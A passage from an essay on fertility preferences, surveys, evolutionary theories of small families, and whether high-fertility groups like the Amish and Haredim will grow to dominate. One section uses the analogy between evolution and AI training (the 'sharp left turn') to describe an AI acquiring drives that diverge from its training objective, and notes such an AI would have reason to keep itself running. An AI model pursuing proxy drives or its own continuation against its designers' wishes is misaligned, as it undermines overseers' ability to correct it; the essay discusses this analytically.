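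Americans' ideal family is slightly larger, with an average of 2.7 children in July 2025, according to Gallup's *Americans' Ideal Family Size Remains Above Two Children*.

For the report *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) and the polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries, from South Korea to Nigeria. They asked respondents for their own ideal number of children, and invited parents to imagine going back to the time before they had children.

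| Percentage naming | None | One | Two | Three | Four or more | No number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, for a family in general (Gallup) | 2 | 4 | 40 | 27 | 15 | 12 |
| Women in 14 countries, for themselves (UNFPA) | 8 | 9 | 38 | 15 | 11 | 19 |
| Men in 14 countries, for themselves (UNFPA) | 7 | 11 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 22 |

Among Americans who gave a number, just over half said two or fewer. The average is above two because some people named four or more, but only 4% of all respondents named five or more. In the 14 countries, the average would be about 2.1 if everyone in the "four or more" group wanted exactly four children, so the true figure is probably a little higher.

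UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026), a larger survey of 108,926 people aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories, gave similar results. UNFPA's *Findings Overview* (2026) reports that two was the most common ideal number of children in five of the seven regional groups. In the other two groups, both in sub-Saharan Africa, people most often named three or four. Men named more children than women did in every region.

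All the respondents were internet users, who tend to be better off than other people in countries where few are online. This may explain a surprising result in the 2025 survey, which was also online. Nater (2025), in *The “real fertility crisis”?*, noted that only 21% of Nigerian women wanted four or more children, while 34% wanted two, although Nigerian women have 4.3 on average. Among Nigerian men, 32% wanted four or more.

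Household interviews in high-fertility countries have found much larger ideal family sizes. In Niger's 2012 Demographic and Health Survey, the ideal number of children averaged about nine among women and eleven among men, more than women there were having. Some respondents give no number and say it is up to God.

In South Korea, 42% of men and 40% of women in the 2025 survey said they wanted two children, although the total fertility rate was about 0.8 that year. Chinese people seem to want fewer. China's National Health Commission reported that women of childbearing age intended to have 1.64 children on average in 2021, down from 1.76 in 2017. The old one-child limit probably explains only part of this. Among married people in their twenties and thirties in urban China, being allowed two children instead of one raised the average ideal number by only about 0.2.

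### Having fewer than the ideal

In most European countries, the birth rate is well below the number of children people consider ideal. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Ideal and Reality in European Family Size* takes several comparisons from Sobotka and Beaujouan's work. Poland's birth rate was 1.2 children per woman, while Polish women considered 2.2 ideal, and in Spain the figures were 1.3 and 2.1. Women were having children later, which lowered these birth rates, so the gap between ideal and actual family size was smaller once families were complete.

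People past childbearing age provide a better measure. In the 14 countries UNFPA surveyed, 31% of respondents aged 50 or over had fewer children than their ideal, and 12% had more. If each of them had missed by one child, meeting everyone's ideal would have added only about 0.2 children to the average family. The real shortfall may be larger, because some people miss by more than one child and others adjust their ideal to match the family they ended up with.

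Nater argues that if two is the preferred number worldwide, a global total fertility rate of about 2.2 must mean that unintended births outnumber missed births, the ones people wanted but didn't have. But two is only the most common answer, and the average ideal in these countries is close to the global fertility rate. Unwanted births in some families could therefore be offsetting missed births in others.

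Some people who want children have none. At the United Nations' *Press Conference by Diene Keita*, which launched the 2026 survey, a UNFPA official reported that 72% of childless women aged 35 to 39 would ideally have children, as would nearly 80% of childless men of that age.

UNFPA surveyed about 10,000 people who had or wanted children, asking what had led them, or was likely to lead them, to have fewer than they first wanted. The most common reason was financial limitations, which 39% named, while 21% named unemployment or insecure work and 19% named housing. About a quarter named a health problem, including difficulty conceiving, 14% said they lacked a suitable partner, and 13% said they had changed their minds. The share who named financial limitations ranged from 58% in South Korea to 19% in Sweden, where 17% named the lack of a partner.

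The lottery studies suggest that lack of money stops fewer people from having children than these answers imply. If a Swedish prize of a million kronor had led 19% of winners to have one more child each, winners would have had 0.19 more children on average. Over ten years, they had 0.033 more. The comparison is rough, because some of the people who cited money were past childbearing age, and others may need a secure job more than a lump sum. But people who say they can't afford another child may also mean that they would rather spend the money on other things, including the children they already have.

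### Whether births follow wishes

The economist Lant Pritchett argued in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* (1994) that differences in how many children women wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between developing countries. Many family-planning experts in the early 1990s thought instead that women in poor countries had large families mainly because they couldn't get contraception. If they were right, high birth rates would be poor evidence of what people wanted.

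He used household surveys to measure how many children people wanted in three ways. The simplest was the average ideal number of children. For the desired fertility rate, he recalculated the TFR without births that took a woman above her ideal number, so a recent fifth birth didn't count if her ideal was four. The wanted fertility rate instead relied on whether women said they wanted more children. The DHS Program also calculates its own version of this rate.

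| | TFR | Average ideal | Desired rate | Wanted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon, 1978 | 6.4 | 8 | 6.1 | 6 |
| Sri Lanka, 1987 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Across the surveys, the desired rate accounted for 92% of the variation in actual fertility and the wanted rate for 89%. Where the desired rate was one child higher, women had about 0.93 more births. Unwanted births were no more common in high-fertility countries than in others. Pritchett concluded that family planning explained at most 5% of the differences in fertility between countries. He argued that contraception costs so little compared with a child that its price rarely determines whether people have one.

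Women with six children may say that six was their ideal because parents don't like to call an existing child unwanted. To avoid this bias, Pritchett used a question about whether women wanted more children in the future. He predicted each country's desired rate from the shares of women with two, four and six children who wanted no more, then compared the prediction with actual births. The relationship hardly changed, at 0.91 births for each desired child.

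The 92% is still weaker evidence than it seems, because the desired rate is calculated by subtracting some unwanted births from the actual rate. The two therefore rise and fall together unless unwanted births vary a great deal. The average ideal number of children, which isn't calculated from actual births, accounted for only 65% of the variation. Pritchett attributed the lower figure mainly to measurement error.

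Critics mostly defended family planning. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed that social and economic changes were very important causes of falling fertility but disputed that family-planning programmes had only a small effect. *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*, a lecture in the Pakistan Development Review, revisited the question with far more surveys and a different way of calculating wanted and unwanted fertility. The method matters because a woman who wants two children has many more years to avoid an unwanted pregnancy than a woman who wants six. If people want fewer children while unwanted births stay constant, couples must have become better at preventing them.

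Isabel Günther and Kenneth Harttgen later repeated Pritchett's analysis. They largely confirmed it but found that women in sub-Saharan Africa were less able than others to have the number of children they wanted, according to *Forming a family is not like playing blackjack*, an article from C-Fam, a conservative American advocacy group.

If Pritchett is even roughly right, people in poor countries were to a large extent having the families they wanted. This supports premise 3, because it makes birth records evidence of what people wanted. But the premise is also weakened, because those wishes ranged from about two children to six or more, and Pritchett thought they depended on parents' social and economic conditions. The number of children people "desire" in his sense therefore already allows for what parents give up to raise them.

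His finding also doesn't apply well to rich countries today. Two is the most common ideal number of children in both the United States and South Korea, but in 2025 the American TFR was about 1.6 and the Korean one about 0.8. Something other than ideals must explain most of that difference.

### If children cost nothing

We would expect answers to cluster at two and three, as they do, if the wish for children were satiable. Respondents could name any number, and they evidently disregarded at least some of their difficulties, since their ideals are higher than the number of children they have. Yet Spanish women, who have 1.3 children on average, gave an average ideal of only 2.1. People's reasons for having children also suggest a limit. UNFPA found that people in all 14 countries rated the joy and satisfaction of raising a child as the most important reason. Raising children takes time and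 attention, which limits how many a parent can enjoy raising, whereas a wish simply to have descendants need not have such a limit.

Ideals also follow local norms, and they can change quickly. Gallup found that 77% of Americans favoured three or more children in 1945. The share was still 70% in 1967, but dropped to 52% by 1971 and to less than 30% by 1986. Neither human nature nor the cost of a child can have changed much in the four years from 1967 to 1971. *The Population Bomb*, a bestseller about the dangers of population growth, came out in 1968, and many respondents may have begun to name the number of children they thought it was responsible to have.

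Growing up among small families may lower people's ideal family size too. In 2001, younger adults in German-speaking Europe, where birth rates had been low for decades, gave an average ideal of about 1.7 children. That figure may not have lasted, since German women of all ages averaged more than 2.1 in 2011.

The answers from Niger are ambiguous in a different way. Large families are normal there, but the average ideal is still only about ten children, which favours satiation at a higher level. But children in Niger often work and later support their parents. In the logarithmic model, a parent who would otherwise stop at two wants ten if each child repays 80% of its cost. So someone whose wish for children has no limit could also answer ten.

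Survey averages usually leave out people who give no number, who make up about a fifth of respondents in UNFPA's 14 countries. Most of them probably haven't decided, would rather not say, or think it isn't up to them, though some could in principle want an unlimited number of children.

Hardly any survey asks how many children people would want if someone else paid the bills and did the work. An American experiment comes fairly close to removing money as a concern. In *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, Behrman, Marshall and Keusch showed 1,785 women aged 18 to 35 descriptions of imaginary families and asked which they preferred. The families differed in number of children, finances, relationships, working hours and the support available to parents. Because finances varied separately from the number of children, a woman could consider a family with four children that had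 no trouble paying its bills.

The women still preferred two children to four. They didn't clearly prefer two to none, one or three, and they cared more about being married and able to pay the bills than about having two children. These are averages, so some women may strongly want three children and others none. Raising children also takes more than money, and four would still take up a great deal of their mother's time.

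One UNFPA result is some evidence against satiation. The 2025 survey also asked what had led, or was likely to lead, people to have more children than they ideally wanted. The most common answer, given by 21%, was an improvement in their economic conditions. If people had no wish for children beyond their ideal number, more money would give them no reason to exceed it. UNFPA says the answer can be interpreted in different ways, because someone who becomes better off may also lose an excuse for resisting a partner or relatives who want another child. But some of these people may have named an ideal that already took into account what they could afford.

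## What evolution made people want

Natural selection favours people who leave more surviving descendants, so it ought to have produced people who turn wealth into children. In *Social versus reproductive success*, Daniel Vining (1986) therefore described the small families of well-off people as the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology, the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. In the modern urban societies he reviewed, people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. The exceptions were people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Sociobiologists had drawn most of their supporting evidence from this group.

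Later studies have partly resolved this puzzle. Swedish men with high lifetime incomes have more children than poor men, and Rosemary Hopcroft (2018) finds the same for wealthy, high-earning men even in societies with very low fertility. She points out that fitness is relative, so a man with two children can be doing well if his neighbours have one. In *Ecological variation in wealth–fertility relationships in Mongolia*, Alexandra Alvergne and Virpi Lummaa add that studies which pool very different groups can hide a positive link between wealth and number of children within each group.

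But a rich man with 2.5 children, though ahead of a poor man with 1.5, could afford five and would be further ahead with them. Why he stops is the part of the puzzle that matters for premise 3, and biologists and others have proposed explanations that imply quite different things about what he wants.

### Wants that used to lead to children

The simplest answer is that people never evolved a wish for many descendants because they didn't need one. For most of human history, people who wanted sex, status and healthy children ended up with descendants whether or not they thought about how many. Contraception now lets people have sex without having children. In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Heidi Colleran (2016) calls this the mismatch view and notes that many evolutionary psychologists hold it, but hardly anyone has developed it into a theory of fertility decline.

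*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster et al., 2002) argues that the link between wealth and births in hunter-gatherer societies is mainly physical. Nearly all of a forager's wealth is food, and a woman who is thin or losing weight is less likely to conceive, so a family that finds more food has more children without deciding to. Having more money does not affect conception in this way.

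Parents also evolved to notice how much a child gains from training. In every foraging society with data, people know that hunting takes many years to learn, and they feed young men who are still learning. Modern labour markets trigger the same response much more strongly. American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only elementary schooling in 1958, and more than 3.5 times as much in 1990. Parents who see this spend more on each child and have fewer children, much as in Becker and Lewis's model. They also spend longer on their own education, and some start having children too late to have the second child they wanted.

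The physical link can't fully explain why richer families in traditional societies have more children. Anthropologists often find this pattern when they measure wealth in food, but *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* (2020) reports that they also find it when they measure material goods, especially for men. A herder, for example, can exchange cattle for another wife. Material wealth therefore led to more births where men could use it to marry more wives, and monogamy may have done as much as money to break that connection.

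Kaplan's emphasis on education is also a little out of date. In 1990, American women aged 35 to 44 who had dropped out of high school averaged 2.77 children, compared with 1.43 for those with graduate degrees. In Hazan and Zoabi's later figures, fertility falls with education and then rises among the most educated women.

If something like this account is right, the conclusion of premise 3 is half true. People have no unlimited wish for descendants, because they have no wish about the total. They want a few other things, and those wants determine how many children they have. That fits the shortage of sperm donors. But it also weakens premise 4, which treats the wish for descendants as a fair test of the wish for scale. Some of the wants that lead people to have fewer children, such as the wish to rank above others, may have no natural limit, so someone could stop at two children because they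 want a great deal of status.

### Everyone a possible king

Robin Hanson argues that people have small families because an evolved strategy for having many descendants now misfires. Among our ancestors, a family with a real chance of putting a child on a throne could gain more descendants by having few children and spending heavily on their status, since a king could father dozens. High rank should have triggered this behaviour, but for most of history only people of high rank were well fed and comfortable, so evolution may have used comfort as the cue instead. If so, almost everyone now behaves this way, whatever their rank, because almost everyone is comfortable by ancient standards.

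In *The Kings and Queens Theory of Fertility*, Richard Hanania tried to test this on 10,108 observations, each for one country in one year between 1950 and 2019. He reasoned that if people respond to an absolute level of wealth, income should affect births most in middle-income countries, and little in countries where nobody is rich enough to feel noble or where everybody is. The correlation between income and births was strongest in the middle. Below $10,000 of income per person, each extra $1,000 went with 0.42 fewer births per woman, or 0.40 after he adjusted for the calendar year. Above $10,000 the correlation almost disappeared, and above $20,000 it was slightly positive.

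The theory accounts well for why birth rates have fallen so low in countries that are still fairly poor, which many other theories struggle to explain. India's income is far below Sweden's but several times that of ancient Rome, whose leaders already worried about the low birth rate of their elite. But Hanania also suggests a more mundane explanation for the shape of his curve. If births rarely fall much below one or two per woman, the curve has to flatten in rich countries, regardless of why it slopes.

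The theory fits history less well. Births fell in France before they fell in England, which was richer. The richest English will-makers had the largest families until about 1780, although under the theory they should have been limiting them. The small families of dukes fit better. Hanania's main objection is that the instinct to limit family size would have to switch off once a man became king, yet a man close to the throne lives in much the same comfort as a king, so comfort could not be the signal. Hanson accepts that people would then have to recognise kingship in some other way, such as by how others treat them, which makes the theory look improvised.

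If true, this explanation would be the biggest problem for the argument from birth rates. Restraint would be a means to a very large number of descendants, and people might drop it once they felt they had won. An AI that gave its users the wealth and deference of monarchs could then trigger a desire for descendants that doesn't show up in census data. Billionaires are the obvious people to check, and they average about three children. A few, like Xu Bo, behave as the theory predicts a king would, but wealth doesn't seem to trigger the desire in the rest.

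### Copying people who have few

People learn most of what they know from others, and they copy some people more than others. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution in the 1980s, argued that this selective copying can spread habits that reduce how many descendants people have. In Colleran's summary, competition for prestigious positions is stiff, so the people who get them have often delayed or given up having children to win them. Others then imitate these people, and copy their family size too.

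An example shows how strong this can be. Suppose half the adults in a population favour small families and have one child each, while the other half favour large families and have three. Three-quarters of the next generation then come from large families. If children took their ideas from their parents, only a quarter would favour small families. If they took their ideas from teachers and managers instead, and 80% of those favoured small families, the share favouring small families would rise from half to 80% in one generation, even though the adults who favoured them had fewer children.

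Copying successful people was a good rule for most of our past, because it saved everyone from having to work out for themselves how to hunt or build a boat. But people can't tell which of a successful person's habits caused the success. Hanson's version of this argument, in *Fertility Fall From Selection Neglect*, is that people look at the rich and successful, ask what their parents did, and find that the parents tended to have few children and spend a lot on each. They rarely look at a generation of ancestors and ask which of them had the most great-grandchildren.

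This explanation fits the timing of the European decline better than the others. Births fell earlier where people spoke a language close to French, and prestige spreads through a shared language more easily than wages do. It also allows the number of children people want to change quickly, as American ideals of family size did around 1970. But imitation could explain nearly any trend, including the baby boom. It also doesn't explain why prestigious people had few children in the first place, so Colleran suggests combining it with the economic explanations.

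If people mostly copy their family size from others, then having two children is a convention, rather than a natural limit on how many children people want or a compromise with a desire for unlimited children. People may still hold to that convention sincerely. An AI that served them would find that they really want two children today, though they might come to really want four if the people they admired began to have four.

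### A long game for more descendants

One theory is that having fewer children can lead to more descendants in the long run. A couple with two children can give each a better education and a larger inheritance. If those advantages pass down and help the grandchildren marry and raise families, the couple could end up with more great-grandchildren than neighbours who had six children. This can happen in several mathematical models. If the theory is right, small families are consistent with the idea that people behave as if they wanted as many descendants as possible. But premise 1 would be false, because such people wouldn't use extra money to have more children.

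Testing it requires records that cover several generations, which Sweden has. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 of the babies born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They used national registers to find the babies' children, grandchildren and later descendants up to the end of 2009. They also knew the occupation of the head of the household each baby was born into, and roughly how many children the parents had.

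Small families helped the next generation get ahead. Compared with people from families of seven or more children, those from families of one or two had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, enough to move an average pupil to around the 63rd percentile. They were also much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantage was greatest for children whose parents already had a good social position, as the theory predicts, and a faint advantage remained two generations later. The size of the family the babies grew up in explained 2.0% of the differences in education among the babies themselves, 1.1% among their children and 0.3% among their grandchildren.

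None of this led to more descendants. The children and grandchildren of people from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry by 40, and they did not have more children. Goodman and colleagues also found that the more children the Uppsala babies went on to have, the more grandchildren they had. The relationship was almost a straight line across the whole range, so people with four children had about twice as many grandchildren as people with two. If having fewer children led to more descendants in the long run, people with a middling number of children would have had the most grandchildren. The Uppsala babies had 1.7 children on average.

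Because the later generations were still having children in 2009, Goodman and colleagues also estimated how many more times each person's genes would be passed on. For each living descendant, they multiplied the number of further children expected for someone of that age and sex by the share of genes inherited from the original person, then added up the results. A grandchild expected to have 1.8 more children would count for 0.25 × 1.8, or 0.45. The number of children a person had accounted for 71% of the variation in this total, and again people with more children had higher totals, with no sign of levelling off.

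An earlier New Mexico study, published by Kaplan, Lancaster and two colleagues in 1995, found the same over a shorter span. It used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque between 1990 and 1993. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) report that the men who fathered the most children, more than twelve, also had the most grandchildren, while the most common family size was two. Children from large families earned less but did not have fewer children as a result. The Swedish study is the better test because the New Mexico study sampled only men and could follow families only as far as grandchildren.

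Neither study was an experiment, so differences between parents could hide the harm of having many children. Among wild animals, parents with larger broods often have young that survive better, because healthy parents manage both. When researchers change the number of young, the relationship reverses. The Swedes who had five children may likewise have been healthier or fonder of family life than those who had two, and passed that on. But for two children to produce more grandchildren than five, each of the five would have to have over 60% fewer children than they otherwise would, and the records show no reduction at all.

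A subtler version of the theory is that small, rich families might be insurance against rare disasters that wipe out the poor. This is harder to rule out, because Sweden had neither a famine nor a war on its soil in the years covered. However, Colleran reports that researchers who modelled this found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which the late-starting, small-family lines outlast the others. In ordinary times, at least, people who stop at two children have fewer descendants than they otherwise would, but those descendants are more successful.

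### From contraception to AI

Writers on AI alignment use these facts as an analogy for AI training. Developers repeatedly adjust an AI so that it scores better on some measure, rather than writing its goals into it directly, and then hope that it has come to want what the measure stands for. Natural selection shaped our ancestors in a similar way, with reproduction as the score.

Nate Soares compares AI training to human evolution in a passage that Jacob Cannell quotes in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Apes ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about their genes. Humans can, but they still did not start eating and mating for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. By analogy, an AI might pick up drives that merely correlate with its objective during training. Nobody would notice the difference until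 the AI became capable enough to satisfy those drives some other way, a moment that Soares calls the sharp left turn.

The Swedish records strengthen the human side of this analogy because they suggest that small families did not lead to more descendants in the long run. If they had, people using contraceptives would still have been doing what selection favours, but less directly.

Cannell replies that Soares should judge humans by their reproductive success, which has been great: they are more than ten thousand times as numerous as one would expect of a typical great ape. He argues that if intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier ones, but we don't. He also notes that some people consciously want descendants, and he expects their genes to spread if other motives for having children fail.

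Readers who commented on Cannell's essay objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to rival genes in the same population, whatever happens to the population's total size. One imagined a gene whose carriers have slightly more young than their neighbours, but which lowers everyone's fertility a little with each copy. It would spread through the whole species even if it drove the species extinct. Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole groups and species. That is true, but most biologists think such selection is much weaker than selection within a population.

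Population size is poor evidence of what people want. The population has multiplied since 1700 mostly because fewer children died, and medicine would have had that effect almost regardless of how people felt about large families. People chose to have fewer children once they could easily control how many they had.

A more generous reply is that selection favours whatever lasts, whether genes, ideas or tools. People may not be filling the world with their own children, but humanity has a fair chance of surviving for a very long time and perhaps of settling other planets, which few products of selection could do. On this view, people have stayed surprisingly close to what selection favours. But survival is useful for almost any goal, so even an AI that completely ignored its designers' wishes would have reason to keep itself going, and this reply gives those designers little comfort. A simpler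 version, which holds up better, is that people still want most of what their ancestors wanted, including food, sex, friends and standing. Surveys show that most people still want children, too. Modern life has changed these wants far less than it has changed how many children they lead to.

The strongest objection is that selection never had reproduction as a target. Fitness is the biologist's measure of how well a trait is spreading, whether that trait is thick fur in a cold climate or thin fur in a warm one. On this view, humans never had a single goal to abandon; a long series of particular pressures shaped them, and they still have most of the resulting drives. An AI's developers, by contrast, can choose one objective and hold it fixed, and a modern system can represent that objective in a way no ape could represent its genes.

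This weakens the claim that AIs will stray as far from their training as humans did from theirs. But the basic warning still holds, because it only requires drives general enough to produce new behaviour in new conditions. Curiosity and the fear of death are very old, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only after people had learned how diseases spread. Training also has the fur problem, because it rewards any drive that happens to produce the right behaviour in the situations the developers thought to include.

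### A score without a ceiling

Whoever is right about AI, the dispute removes one common reason for expecting people to be scale-seeking. Natural selection favors more surviving descendants without limit. Other things being equal, a gene that led to six surviving children always spread faster than one that led to five. If people simply wanted what selection favored, everyone would want unlimited descendants. They plainly don't, so their evolutionary history is no evidence that they secretly want millions.

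People's drives differ from what selection favored, which was leaving more descendants, but that difference is not evidence that their wants are satiable. Selection produced both hunger, which a meal satisfies, and the wish to outrank rivals, which can last through any number of promotions. Similarly, if training on some objective left an AI with a different drive, that alone would not tell us whether a modest amount would satisfy it.

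Selection also had very little chance to shape how people feel about large numbers of descendants. Apart from a few rulers like Moulay Ismail, nobody could have hundreds of children, so it made no difference whether a person would have valued the three-hundredth. Even at ordinary family sizes, as long as few couples limited births within marriage, someone who would have been content with two children often ended up with the same six as someone who longed for ten. Contraception let people choose how many children to have, which exposed their wishes to selection, perhaps for the first time.

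## Whether groups that want more children will take over

Today's birth rates reflect the wishes of people alive now. If people who want large families pass that wish on, each generation will contain more of them, and later generations may not be content with two children.

Robin Hanson made this argument in *Future Fertility*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compares humanity to a young woman who finds no wish for children in herself but wants them very much ten years later. Humanity can't learn by introspection what its descendants will want either, but Hanson thinks selection gives some guidance. Suppose people differ in how many children they have, inherit some of that difference through genes or upbringing, and choose freely while paying roughly what a child really costs. In the long run, a substantial part of the population will then be people inclined to double their numbers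 at least once a century, which takes only about two and a half surviving children per couple.

Hanson also argues that the economy can't keep doubling every century forever. Population would eventually outgrow it, and income per person would fall until people could afford only enough children to replace themselves. He is considering the next thousand to million years, and he makes an exception for a world with strong central coordination, which could limit births everywhere.

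The economist Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib that he agreed, at least for flesh-and-blood people, but found the prospect less grim. Population and income per person have so far risen together, so the point where more people make everyone poorer may be a long way off. A family that dislikes the trend can have fewer children and leave them land and shares, which gain value as the population grows. As long as its members replace themselves, their descendants will be outnumbered but won't die out. "Subsistence" would only mean that the average person could only just afford two children. Anyone who had one child fewer could buy an enormous amount of art and entertainment.

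One of Caplan's readers doubted that a vast majority would let a small, rich minority keep its property. But Caplan's last point doesn't depend on whether it would. He takes Hanson to be predicting that our descendants will care much more about having children than we do. If they do, premise 3 could be true of people today but false of their descendants.

### How long a takeover takes

Suppose a group makes up 1% of a country. Its couples have three surviving children each, so it grows by half every generation, while everyone else has 1.6 and shrinks by a fifth. The ratio of the group to the rest rises by a factor of 1.5/0.8, or 1.875, each generation. The group is 45% of the population after seven generations and 61% after eight, which is about 240 years if a generation lasts thirty. The country's population meanwhile falls to 37% of its original size, then recovers, and passes the old level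 in the twelfth generation.

This assumes that nobody leaves the group. The next table shows what happens if some of its children leave each generation and have small families like everyone else.

| Children who leave | Group's growth per generation | Generations until it is a majority | Its share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 8 | 100% |
| 10% | 35% | 10 | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 15 | 57% |
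| 25% | 12.5% | Never | 46% |
| One in three | 0% | Never | 29% |

If a fifth of the children leave, the takeover takes about 450 years instead of 240. If a quarter leave, the group keeps growing but never becomes a majority. The original majority dwindles, so nearly all the outsiders are eventually descended from people who left the group. If a third leave, the group stops growing and the country's population eventually falls to 3.5% of its starting size.

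### Inherited family size

Large families could also become more common without any organised group, if genes affect how many children people have. The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. In countries that have been through the demographic transition, most estimates of the heritability of fertility from twins, adoptees and families are between 0.2 and 0.4. Before the transition, when few couples limited births, it seems to have been close to zero.

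Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this kind of inheritance to the UN's forecasting method. Their model relies on the fact that children come disproportionately from large families. If half of all women have no children and half have four, the average woman has two, but every child has a mother with four. The model uses a formula from animal breeding:

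change in fertility per generation = *h*² × (θ − *f*).

Here *f* is the average number of children per woman, θ (theta) is the average size of the family a child comes from, and *h*² is the heritability, which Collins and Page set at 0.3. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises when births happen independently at a steady average rate. Under that distribution, θ is always one more than *f*, so the model adds 0.3 children per woman every thirty years, whatever the starting level.

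That raises the median forecast for Europe's TFR at the end of this century from 1.83 to 2.46, and the world's from 1.82 to 2.21. World population in 2100 is forecast to be 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion, and still growing.

Birth rates so far haven't risen as selection would predict. France began limiting births about eight generations ago. At 0.3 children per woman per generation, selection alone would have added 2.4 since then, but French women now have about three fewer children than they did in 1800. Heritability may have been lower for part of that time, but other changes more than cancelled whatever selection added. An earlier forecast also failed. *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* (Collins and Richards, 2012) proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' birth rates was the start of a broad increase towards above-replacement levels, but that rise ended around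 the financial crisis.

Collins and Page admit that their forecast assumes no new shocks or ways of life that reduce births, such as robotics, AI or very attractive virtual reality might bring. They reply that any new influence would have to differ from those the growing families have already withstood, because people who have four children despite contraception and demanding careers won't be deterred by more of the same pressures. This is a good argument for the very long run, but a new way of life can spread in a decade, while each generation of selection takes thirty years. In a model by Kolk and two colleagues, which Collins and Page discuss, fertility can stay low as long as new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing quickly.

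Hanson now doubts that selection will soon reverse the fall. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a later Overcoming Bias post, he finds it suspicious that people expect selection to do this now, when it didn't rescue the declining Greek and Roman empires or stop the fall of the last few centuries. The ancient examples are weak evidence if the heritability of fertility was close to zero before modern birth control, but the last few centuries are better evidence. One of the 2018 paper's two authors replied under the post that anyone who expects a long decline must explain how culture can keep outweighing selection, whose effect accumulates every generation.

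### Large families that don't last

A population can shrink for ever even if it contains a group with large families whose children mostly follow their parents. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, showed this with a model of two types of women. If nobody switches from the low-fertility type to the high-fertility type, the latter grows only if

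*p* × *F* > 1,

where *F* is the number of daughters each high-fertility woman has and *p* is the share of them who keep her type. With 1.5 daughters each, *p* has to be above two-thirds, which is why the group in the table stops growing when one child in three leaves.

In their own example, daughters can switch type in either direction. High-fertility women have an average of 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women have an average of 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom become high-fertility. The high-fertility type ends up as three-quarters of the population, and mothers' and daughters' family sizes are clearly correlated, but the population still shrinks by just over 1% a generation. So the correlations that Collins and Page rely on aren't enough by themselves to show that growth will resume.

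*F* can also fall. Arenberg and colleagues compared women born in the early 1950s with those born in the late 1980s in 48 mostly poorer countries, and found that births by age 30 fell in all but two. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and births fell in every group. In the United States, religious women still have more children than others, but completed fertility fell by about a fifth in both groups between women born in the 1940s and the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

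These figures describe broad categories such as religious Americans or rural Indian Muslims. Selection could work through a much smaller group, as long as its members keep having large families and their children stay in the group.

### The Amish and the ultra-Orthodox

The Amish of North America, a Christian group that limits its use of modern technology, easily meet the condition. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their number at 421,200, up 32% since 2017. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. Each couple therefore has more than four children who stay, about twice the number needed for replacement. The college says the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At the past year's growth rate of only 2.5%, doubling would take 28 years, though estimates for a single year are rough.

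Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, are more numerous and have even larger families. Researchers disagree on how many there are because they have to infer who is Haredi from other records. *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* (Regev and Miletzky, 2026) uses an algorithm that relies heavily on which schools people attended. *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) gives higher figures.

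| | Regev and Miletzky | Cahaner and Malach |
|---|---|---|
| Haredi population, 2025 | 1.31 million | 1.45 million |
| Share of Israel's population | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| Births per woman | 6.2 (2023) | 6.5 (2021–2023) |
| Growth per year | 3.45% | 4.2% |

Regev and Miletzky expect Haredim to make up about 22% of Israelis in 2065, compared with 32% in the official forecast. Their institute has a stake in the question, since its founder objects in the report's preface to analyses that present Haredim as a threat to Israel's future. But their lower growth rate does account for people leaving the Haredi community, which reduces annual growth from 3.85% to 3.45%.

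They estimate that 13.5% of young Haredim leave, while 1.5% of other young Jews join. Tercatin reports in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious* that the share of people raised Haredi who no longer identify as such rose from 8.9% of those born between 1982 and 1986 to 12.5% of those born between 1997 and 2001. The Israel Democracy Institute projected that about 420,000 people would leave between 2017 and 2067. Even so, if women have 6.2 children on average and 13.5% of those children leave, more than five per woman stay. About two-thirds would have to leave before the group stopped growing. Those who leave may not have small families either, because two-thirds of them still call themselves religious or traditional-religious.

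A fall in births is the more likely obstacle. Haredi women had 7.3 children on average at the peak in 2003, and the average has since dropped by more than one. Regev and Miletzky link the decline to housing costs, cuts in child allowances and women's more demanding jobs. Among Sephardic Haredim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East, the average has fallen from 6.9 to 5.3. Haredi women in Tel Aviv have 3.4 children on average, less than half the figure in some other towns, though Haredim who want smaller families may choose to live in Tel Aviv.

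Haredi fertility was also much lower in the 1950s, at 4.8 children per woman, before the ideal of lifelong religious study for men took hold. A change that fast can't be genetic, and it could reverse. In the 1970s, Israel's Arab citizens had higher fertility than Haredim and would have seemed the group most likely to take over, but their rate has since fallen from 6.2 to 2.6.

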